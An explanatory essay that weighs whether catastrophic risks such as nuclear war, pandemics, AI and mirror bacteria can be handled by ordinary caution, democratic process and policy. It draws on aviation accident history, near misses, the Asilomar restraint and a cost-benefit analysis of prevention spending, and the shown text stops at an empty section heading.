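# Whether Catastrophic Risks Can Be Handled by Ordinary Caution, Democratic Politics and Policy Change

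## Ordinary means, exceptional means and catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would do grave harm across much of the world. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and accidents or attacks involving new technologies, all of which appear in the list that Congress added to the U.S. Code in 2022. Societies already handle many smaller dangers, such as house fires, unsafe cars and contaminated food, by familiar methods. People take care, voters replace governments that fail, legislatures pass laws, courts and agencies enforce them, and governments pay for protection.

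Writers on catastrophe disagree about how far ordinary caution, democratic politics and policy change can reach. Some think these methods are enough for nearly everything, while others think they would be enough if governments used them seriously. Still others think that a few dangers call for powers democracies do not normally grant, or that nothing would help against some dangers. Some of this disagreement arises only because people use the same words for very different events.

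### What counts as a catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold at which a very bad event becomes a global catastrophe. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley set it at 5 billion deaths, well over half of everyone alive, and note that no event in history has reached it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a lower threshold in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He defines the devastation of civilization as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

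Other thresholds are far lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines a harm from AI as catastrophic if it involves more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilizational-scale damage to things without a price, such as democratic norms. California SB 53 (2025), which regulates developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power, sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Congress set no number and required only that events be serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

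Thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe range from 50 deaths to 5 billion, a factor of a hundred million. They differ this much because people choose a threshold to suit the question they are asking. Bostrom wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or a world government, and something well short of extinction would be. California was mostly asking companies to publish and report, which is a small burden, so a low threshold is easier to defend.

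An existential catastrophe is worse in kind. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Shulman and Thornley use a nearly equivalent definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Permanence is the hardest condition to meet, since a collapse would not qualify if people recovered from it after several thousand years. Congress adopted a narrower definition, human extinction alone, so a worldwide tyranny that never ended could be an existential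 catastrophe for Bostrom but not in American law.

Risk estimates can vary greatly depending on the term used for the outcome. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the same period at about 5 per cent. The second estimate is about fifty times the first, but the two are consistent because they refer to different outcomes.

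### Manageable at one threshold, unmanageable at another

Whether most catastrophic risks are manageable depends partly on the threshold for a catastrophe. A threshold of a million deaths includes the First World War, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. Governments did not prevent these events, but they responded with mixed success and the affected societies recovered. This record offers evidence both for and against calling such risks manageable. The monetary part of the survey's threshold includes still more events, since a single severe hurricane can cost over $100 billion. No past event has killed 5 billion people. Few people would be left to organize relief after one that did, so "manageable" would have to mean something close to "preventable".

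Probability estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave an average 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if nobody took additional measures. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to their more lenient definition. The forecasters were also different people answering different questions, so the threshold may not explain all of it, but a reader who saw the two figures without their definitions could overestimate how much the groups disagree.

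Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to estimate how much risk would remain if organizations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", which is close to a description of ordinary means. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell sharply, to 12 per cent, but Saeri and colleagues say that many frameworks for governing risk would still class that level as intolerable. They deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, so the experts may have pictured different policies.

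The word "most" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the number of dangers or to their share of the total risk. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at about 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. A world that dealt fully with pandemics and nuclear weapons but did nothing about AI would have handled two of the three dangers, yet roughly three-quarters of their combined risk would remain.

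### Caution, democratic process and policy change

Caution is what people do about a danger whether or not a new law requires it. Engineers test designs and add safety margins, laboratories train their staff, and companies hold back products they do not yet understand. When something goes wrong, investigators work out why and the next version is different. Bostrom traces these habits to long experience with recurring hazards such as dangerous animals, poisonous foods, epidemics, car crashes and industrial disasters like Bhopal.

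The democratic process covers elections, legislative debate, public hearings, a free press and review by the courts. They settle who may impose burdens on whom, and they give the people who bear a danger a way to remove the officials who neglected it. They do not by themselves make a reactor or a virus safer.

Democratic politics produces policy change in the form of statutes, regulations, liability (the duty to pay for harm one has caused), taxes, public spending and treaties. Preventive policies aim to avoid or soften a disaster, while relief repairs the damage afterwards. Shulman and Thornley give examples of prevention from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, including better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic.

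Two laws already mentioned apply ordinary policymaking to catastrophic risk. In 2022 Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with more than a dozen other parts of government, and to report within a year and then every ten years. In 2025 California required large AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and gave developers of the models trained with the most computing power 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Both laws require people to assess and report risks, but neither requires a licence to build or release a dangerous technology.

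### What makes a measure exceptional

Almost any government action feels exceptional to the people it restrains, so "exceptional" needs a test. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, offered one in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They were responding to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the car. Thompson argued that the most urgent discussions about AI policy are fundamentally disagreements over that question.

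Kapoor and Narayanan's test has three marks, each a matter of degree:

- **Precaution.** The government restricts an activity because of harm that it anticipates, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- **Burden on people not responsible.** The restriction falls on, say, the maker of a tool and its honest users, when someone else would commit the crime.
- **Bypassing normal governance.** Officials act through emergency declarations or executive orders, and so avoid the procedures that make restrictions on liberty answerable to the public.

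A measure can count as extraordinary without having all three features. The more of them it has, the stronger the justification it needs, and the justification must be stronger still if a less restrictive measure could deal with the same risk.

How exceptional a restriction is depends partly on who imposes it. Suppose the worry is that criminals will use AI to break into hospital computers. One response is to require companies to get a government licence before releasing a powerful new model. This is precautionary, because it can stop a model that nobody has yet used in an attack, and it burdens the company and its law-abiding customers. It would also bypass normal governance if a president imposed it alone under emergency powers, but not if Congress debated and passed it as a statute.

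Another response, paying for defence, has none of the marks. The government could fund security specialists to attack hospital systems with AI tools and find the weak points before real attackers do, and could reward outsiders who report flaws. Spending this money before any attack is precautionary in the everyday sense, but Kapoor and Narayanan's mark concerns restriction, and the spending restricts nobody. Taxpayers who have never hacked a hospital would bear the cost, as they do for any public service, and a legislature would have to approve the funds.

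Measures between these two cases are harder to sort. Kapoor and Narayanan list better screening of orders for synthetic DNA among the defences that do not require extraordinary intervention. But a government that made such screening compulsory would be restricting suppliers and their customers, nearly all of them innocent, before any attack. Such a law seems to bear two marks, even though it could pass in the usual way. They also describe American controls on the export of advanced chips as a "modest" intervention, because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. Much accepted regulation probably bears a mark or two, so the test works better for comparing measures than for dividing them into two groups.

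### Four positions

The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that ordinary means suffice. In a newspaper essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he writes that genuine threats should be treated "not as apocalypses-in-waiting but as problems to be solved". He considers climate change and nuclear war nowhere near solved, but he recommends familiar tools: carbon pricing, cleaner energy, stronger international institutions and verified reductions in nuclear arsenals. He wants more persuasion, pressure and political will.

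Shulman and Thornley also rely on a familiar tool, cost-benefit analysis, but they are much more critical of how governments now use it. Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a policy with the money value of its benefits, including lives saved. They argue that this method already implies far more spending on prevention than the United States undertakes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They expect a policy based on it to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one built on an overriding concern for the far future, though they do not claim it would eliminate the risk.

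Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and business. They found widespread doubt that existing arrangements were adequate, and several interviewees thought better ones would come only after a disaster. The researchers recruited this small sample through personal contacts, though it included some very senior officials.

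Kapoor and Narayanan belong somewhere between Pinker on one side and Shulman and Thornley on the other. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they made resilience, the capacity to withstand a harm and recover from it, their main answer to catastrophic risks from AI. In 2026 they added that resilience depends on the normal process of policymaking, and that the United States is not very good at it. Narayanan is more optimistic in a set of slides based on their joint work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*: "We have work to do but we're on track."

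Bostrom is the best-known proponent of the view that some risks call for exceptional means. He argues that if a future invention let almost any small group kill millions, a general ability to protect civilization would require far greater powers of preventive policing and global governance than any society has had. He leaves open whether such an invention is possible, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it isn't. Thompson appears to hold a milder version of this view. Kapoor and Narayanan read him as supporting "extraordinary" limits on what AI companies may sell, though they note that he leaves the details vague.

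People feel that some risks have no remedy more often than they argue for it. Pinker opposes this view, though he concedes that the sun will one day boil away the oceans. He borrows the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's phrase "collapse anxiety" for the fear that civilization may implode and nobody can do anything about it. Bostrom comes closest to defending the view in scholarly work, but only for particular cases. He wrote in 2002 that before the middle of the twentieth century humanity faced no significant existential risk that it had the power to do anything about. Among present possibilities, he listed a physics experiment that tips empty space into a lower-energy state and sends out a bubble of destruction at the speed of light. Nobody could stop or outrun such a bubble. Bostrom added that the best current theories seem to rule it out, but he still favoured outside review of risky experiments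 beforehand.

Bostrom took different positions on different dangers within one paper. He wanted more money for asteroid-tracking surveys, which he thought were fairly cheap. For pandemics, he recommended disease monitoring, stockpiled antidotes and rehearsals of emergency quarantine. He was willing to consider a preemptive strike on a country that refused to regulate self-replicating nanotechnology, bacteria-sized machines that could consume the living world.

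## How caution works and why it depends on surviving mistakes

Many familiar precautions were introduced after an accident. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong, a regulator or manufacturer changed something, and that kind of accident became rarer. Commercial aviation is a good example because airlines and governments keep unusually thorough records of what fails.

### From accident to rule

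On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner was descending in bad weather towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. The controller cleared the crew for the approach, which they took as permission to descend directly to 1,800 feet. They were about 44 miles out, and the minimum altitude on their chart there was 3,400 feet. The captain noticed the higher minimum on the way down, but the crew concluded that it didn't apply to them. The plane hit Mount Weather, Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

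The investigators put the main blame on the pilots, but *Boeing 727-231*, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) case history of the crash, lists their other findings. One view on the chart left out the higher minimum. Pilots and controllers disagreed about who was responsible for keeping the plane clear of the ground, and the FAA had known for several years that the wording of clearances caused confusion. After the crash, the FAA changed its rules for pilots and controllers and ordered airlines to install a ground proximity warning system by December 1975. This device tracks the plane's height with a radio altimeter and gives a spoken warning if the ground is coming up too fast. The FAA says that the device and its successor helped cut crashes of this type from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million.

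Flying as a whole has become much safer too. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that there was one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk has halved about once a decade, according to *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* from MIT News. Barnett credits technology, training and the work of safety agencies, but the study didn't try to measure how much each contributed. Some of the improvement may owe little to accident investigation.

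The cycle also works better in some places than in others. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 as an international convention requires. In Africa the figure was 19 per cent, and African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 1.32 worldwide. Weak investigation may be part of the reason, but it can't be the only one, because a group of former Soviet republics completed 81 per cent of their reports and still had about twice the worldwide accident rate.

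### Making firms pay

Rules often come after a hazard has hurt someone, but liability can encourage firms to take care before then. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. Insurance weakens this incentive because the insurer pays the claim, but for the same reason the insurer may inspect the premises, require safeguards and charge careless customers more.

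The incentive weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the firm could pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but a court can take no more than the company has, so the company's own expected loss is only $10 million a year. A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk would spare the public $5 billion in expected harm each year. It would save the company only $5 million, so a company that looked only at its own finances would not buy it.

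Compulsory insurance raises the limit on how much whoever causes harm can pay, but insurers can run out of money too. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full cost of a bad reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what nuclear operators could owe.

Courts also need to know whom to hold responsible. After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and a cockpit recording, and only a few companies are likely to be responsible. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe a harder case, in which one firm trains a general-purpose AI model and others adapt it for purposes the first firm may know nothing about. With several parties involved, it is difficult to say whose failure caused a particular harm.

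### When the first failure is the last

Learning from accidents therefore depends on demanding conditions. Enough people must survive to investigate and change things. Similar events must recur, or nobody can tell whether a change helped. Investigators must be able to trace the harm to a cause, and the people who caused it must be able to pay. The TWA crash met all these conditions. Although it was terrible for the families, it was a small event for the airline industry, which kept flying the same approach the next day with the same kinds of aircraft.

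Bostrom argued in 2002 that the usual policy of seeing what happens and limiting the damage cannot work for existential risks, because it depends on surviving mistakes. If a disaster ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People would have to foresee new kinds of danger and accept the economic costs and moral drawbacks of acting early.

Bostrom also concluded that laws, moral norms, social attitudes and national security policies may not suit dangers that societies would not survive, because they grew out of experience with dangers that societies did survive. Fear may also be a poor guide, because nobody has ever witnessed such a disaster. He worried that democracies would find it hard to act before a visible demonstration of the stakes, and that the demonstration "might itself be the end".

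The argument is hard to fault about the final event but less convincing about what comes before it. Bostrom himself noted that impacts by smaller meteors help scientists estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy the species. In *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, Burton makes the related objection that sorting catastrophes into types and giving each a probability encourages people to think of them as single events that either happen or don't. Most would be the outcome of a longer process, which Burton thinks deserves more attention because people can intervene in it.

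If Burton is right, ordinary learning could still work on the earlier stages. A laboratory that lets a mild germ escape can learn something about containing a deadly one. How much carries over varies. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs that did not explode. Engineers could learn a good deal about arming switches from the accident, but nobody could learn from it how two governments would behave in a crisis.

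### Resilience, and accidents that nobody can prevent

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave nearly the opposite advice in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which tries to predict and prevent dangers, from resilience, which copes with them once they appear. He argued against relying on anticipation because people can imagine far more dangers than will ever arrive and are bad at picking the real ones. Money spent on the wrong guesses is then unavailable when something unexpected happens. Forbidding every trial that might go wrong also harms people, because new medicines and machines prevent harm as well as causing it. Wildavsky thought societies became safer by trying many things on a small scale, correcting the failures and growing richer, since wealth helps with almost any emergency.

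Wildavsky accepted that anticipation made sense for dangers that are likely and well understood, so his dispute with Bostrom is over dangers that are poorly understood and might be terminal. His method needs trials whose failures stay small, and it helps little when the first failure could spread across the world. But his warning about wrong guesses does apply to Bostrom, who in 2002 put the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology at the top of a rough ranking of sudden extinction risks. Nobody has built such machines in the 24 years since. That doesn't refute the forecast, which had no date, but a government that had spent heavily on the danger would have gained little from the spending so far.

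The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that learning could make every technology safe. He wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his account, two features together make serious accidents unavoidable. One is complex interaction, where small faults in separate parts combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand as they happen. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to think. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Managers also face a dilemma, because operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires strict central control.

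Such accidents could still be rare, but Perrow's question was whether people could bear the worst of them. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict research on recombinant DNA, and tolerate and improve systems such as chemical plants and airlines.

Researchers at Berkeley disagreed with him. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power companies, and found organizations that ran dangerous, complicated systems with very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems and a willingness to report mistakes. The aviation record since 1984 supports their view. But a carrier crew practises landings every day and can learn from its many small errors. No organization can practise a nuclear war this way, or find out from a drill whether its safeguards would hold in a real one.

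### How little a clean record proves

People often take comfort from the fact that a disaster has never happened. A short calculation shows how much comfort is justified.

Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in any one year, and assume that it stays the same and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years in a row without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now find the value of *p* at which such a lucky run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

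(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* years pass with no event, the record alone lets them say only that the yearly chance is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.

No country has used nuclear weapons in war for 81 years. By the rule of three, which divides three by the number of years without an event to get a 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk, this record is compatible with a risk as high as 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, there would be an 85 per cent chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years. The true risk could be far lower. Ord's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century works out at about 0.05 per cent a year, roughly a seventieth of the upper bound,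 and the record is compatible with that too. Ruling out a yearly risk of one in a thousand would take 3,000 years without nuclear war, during which the weapons and the governments holding them would have changed greatly.

Airlines don't have this problem, because every flight is a trial. IATA counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of which ended in fatal accidents. Even if none had, a single year would have been enough to conclude that the risk was below about one in 13 million flights.

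Extinction adds a further difficulty because it leaves no one to observe it. Bostrom warns against inferring from life's long survival on Earth that it is hard to destroy. Even if disasters wiped out life on most planets like this one before intelligence evolved, anyone able to ask the question would live on one of the exceptions and see an unbroken record of survival. The distortion is weaker for disasters that would leave plenty of survivors to record them, as many nuclear wars would. Bostrom also concedes that researchers have not settled how to reason about these effects, so they can't be used to raise a risk estimate by any particular amount.

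### What near misses add

Near misses supply some of the information that a clean record lacks. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. A faulty computer chip produced another false alarm the following June. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Each alarm had a cause that engineers could look for and fix. After the 1979 alarm, the Americans built a separate site for running tests to keep test data off the live system.

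Near misses like these are harder to turn into a probability. The yearly risk of accidental war is the number of near misses in a year multiplied by the chance that any one ends in war. Historians can count the near misses, although secrecy hides some. The chance of escalation is mostly guesswork, since none has yet ended in war. People can disagree about whether the 1983 near miss shows that the system worked or that avoiding war depended on who was on duty that night.

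People also can't learn from a near miss they never hear about. NASA recounts that six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. According to the official accident report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, United learned of the incident through an anonymous reporting programme and warned its own crews. After the crash, the FAA set up an incident reporting system to catch unsafe conditions before they caused accidents.

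Fifty years later, on 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people, even though official data already contained warnings. Investigators reviewed 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 and found 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. None ended in a collision. The close encounters were a much better warning than the absence of collisions, which by the rule of three could exclude only rates above one collision in about 315,000 operations, or nearly one a year at this airport.

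After one earlier near miss, a local working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA left the route in place and closed part of it only after the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, described the wider failure in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Parts of that failure resemble what Perrow described. The airliner's collision warning system worked as designed, which meant it held back its most urgent alerts at low altitude, and overlapping radio transmissions blocked critical instructions. But the accident was foreseeable, and the NTSB names the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations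 as part of the probable cause.

The repair has been slow as well, even in an industry with one of the best safety records in the world. The NTSB found that a collision avoidance system using ADS-B In, which receives position signals from other aircraft, could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, and it made 50 recommendations. Six months later, in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) complained that the country was no closer to closing many of the serious gaps. House and Senate negotiators agreed on requirements for ADS-B In only in November 2026, nearly 22 months after the collision, and they were still arguing over the provisions for military aircraft, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*.

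### Restraint before anyone is hurt

Biologists have at least twice held back without waiting for a disaster. If people became careful only after one, Bostrom's argument would leave very little hope for ordinary caution.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg, who had postponed an experiment of this kind, joined ten colleagues in asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that some experiments should wait but that most research could resume under precautions matched to the danger, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not live outside the lab. In 1976 the National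 Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

Asilomar disproves the claim that caution only ever follows harm, because the biologists stopped their experiments before anyone had been hurt. The absence of an epidemic doesn't show that their precautions prevented one, since the experiments may never have been very dangerous. The restraint delayed most researchers by only months, and many of them depended on a government funder that could enforce the rules.

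Heeding the warning about mirror bacteria would require more, because scientists would have to give up a goal permanently. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but known life consistently uses one form of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, might fail to recognize it.

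In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about the danger of mirror life, as CNRS Le journal reports in *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. In a *Science* paper quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, they concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of them had once worked towards mirror life and then decided against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

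No mirror organism exists, but Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that one could become possible in 10 to 30 years. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue that responding afterwards would fail because the first successful experiment might already be beyond containment. They also reject adjusting policy along the way, because there are few reliable early warnings. They want the United States to promise never to build a mirror organism, and to work with China on shared restraint. They would still prepare countermeasures, but only as a limited fallback, so their strategy relies little on resilience in Wildavsky's sense.

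Much of the response to mirror biology by late 2026 has been discussion, along with some pressure from funders. In 2026, the American National Academies published the proceedings of their workshop on the subject. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for international guardrails well before anyone can make a mirror organism. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, lists work towards mirror organisms among its examples of research open to misuse in its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk*. It also planned to add a question to its grant forms from early 2026 to help applicants meet that policy, according to *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*. A worldwide moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA were all still proposals in July 2026, when BBC Science Focus published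 *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

No research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism now. Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China all later funded projects on it, some as recently as 2019. Restraint is easier here than for many technologies because mirror bacteria have few obvious uses. Mirror molecules are useful, particularly as drugs that last longer in the body, but researchers can make them without making a living cell.

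Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence that they would escape the immune system was weak. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Perrin also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror cells. Scientists can safely investigate some of these questions by testing mirror molecules without making mirror cells, and funders are offering grants for that work.

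Researchers also disagree about where mirror-life research should stop. A cell needs ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, and many scientists regard a working mirror ribosome as the milestone to watch. Some would allow one, provided nobody put it into a cell, because it could make useful mirror molecules cheaply. Others would rather nobody built one. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a later warning and whose company explores mirror proteins, wants the limit set well short of a living organism, because if it were set just short of one, even a small breach would put the world at risk.

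## Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes

If people cannot wait to learn from a disaster how much protection they needed, they have to decide in advance how much is worth buying. Governments already do this for smaller dangers. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required American agencies to compare costs and benefits before issuing major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies gave the comparison too little attention.

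The judge Richard Posner argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments could apply cost-benefit analysis even to human extinction. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), he was one of the first to suggest it. Jason Matheny formally estimated in 2007 that halving this century's risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact would be worth far more than it cost.

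### Pricing a small risk of death

Economists value life-saving policies by finding out what people will pay to make their own death slightly less likely. Some researchers ask people directly in surveys. Others look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or at how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies rely more on surveys.

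Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $7 million the value of a statistical life. It adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, so it doesn't measure what anyone would accept in return for certain death. The U.S. Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty.

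Analysts also discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, a dollar's worth of safety ten years from now counts as 51 cents today, compared with 74 cents at 3 per cent.

Posner also ran the method backwards, dividing what a government spends on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause. The result is roughly the probability at which the spending would make sense if it removed the whole risk. At $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* put American spending on asteroid tracking at $4 million a year, which would make sense at a yearly risk of about 1 in 580 million. The same article gives the yearly chance of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs as 1 in 100 million. On those figures, the government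 was spending too little, even counting only American lives and the largest asteroids.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They combine Ord's estimates to get a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is more than half of a world population below 9 billion. An average American would therefore have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one over the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

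Their proposed remedies are mostly familiar kinds of public spending. These include vaccines, protective equipment, a network that would search wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material, more inspectors for nuclear sites, and research on AI safety. They also want the United States to take its long-range missiles off hair-trigger alert. The costs they list total $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion.

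They then suppose that all this would lower the risk of a global catastrophe that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

Fall in each American's risk of death: 0.1 points × 5/9 = about 0.055 points

American lives saved in expectation: 0.055 per cent × 330 million = 181,500

Value at $7 million each: $1.27 trillion

Value after ten years' discounting at 7 per cent: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

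The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost by about 60 per cent. Little of the benefit depends on future generations, since about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share alone is worth about $517 billion, which is more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make their case harder to prove. They used the lowest official value of a life and the highest discount rate, and assumed that the government would pay the full cost at the start while the benefit arrived only at the end. They think cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

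### Where the case fails

The calculation depends most on how much the programme would reduce risk, which is also the least certain input. To defend their estimate, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to consider whether their programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand of them. They find that plausible but have no measurements to support it.

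The table shows the results for larger and smaller cuts, with the cost fixed at $400 billion. The cautious columns use a value of $7 million per life and a 7 per cent discount rate, and the others use $11.8 million and 3 per cent.

| Cut in the decade's risk | Benefit, cautious | Benefit ÷ cost | Benefit, less cautious | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
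| 0.1 points | $646 billion | 1.6 | $1.6 trillion | 4.0 |
| 0.05 points | $323 billion | 0.8 | $805 billion | 2.0 |
| 0.02 points | $129 billion | 0.3 | $322 billion | 0.8 |

On the cautious inputs, the programme is worth its cost only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. On the less cautious inputs, the threshold is 0.025 points, or 1 in 4,000. Someone who thought the whole risk for the decade was only 1 in 5,000 would reject the programme on either set of inputs, because even eliminating the risk would not be worth $400 billion. People who accept Ord's estimates need to believe only that the programme would remove about a thirtieth of the risk to think it worth the cost.

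An official might reasonably hesitate to spend $400 billion on a guess, although an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. Most of the spending can also be justified with less speculation. About $300 billion of the $320 billion in listed costs is for pandemics, and pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened roughly once a century. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, only slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year that the pandemic measures cost. But Shulman and Thornley expect a bigger reduction, and the $16 trillion estimate was based on about half the deaths that the country eventually recorded.

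That leaves up to $20 billion for nuclear and AI risks. On the cautious inputs, the decade's risk would need to fall by only about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 32,000, for this spending to be worthwhile. Assessing the items separately also helps with an objection to the original calculation, that a package with benefits 1.6 times its costs may contain some excellent projects and others that a government should refuse. The nuclear and AI items look like the best value, though the case for them still depends on guesswork about events that have never happened.

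### Present voters and future generations

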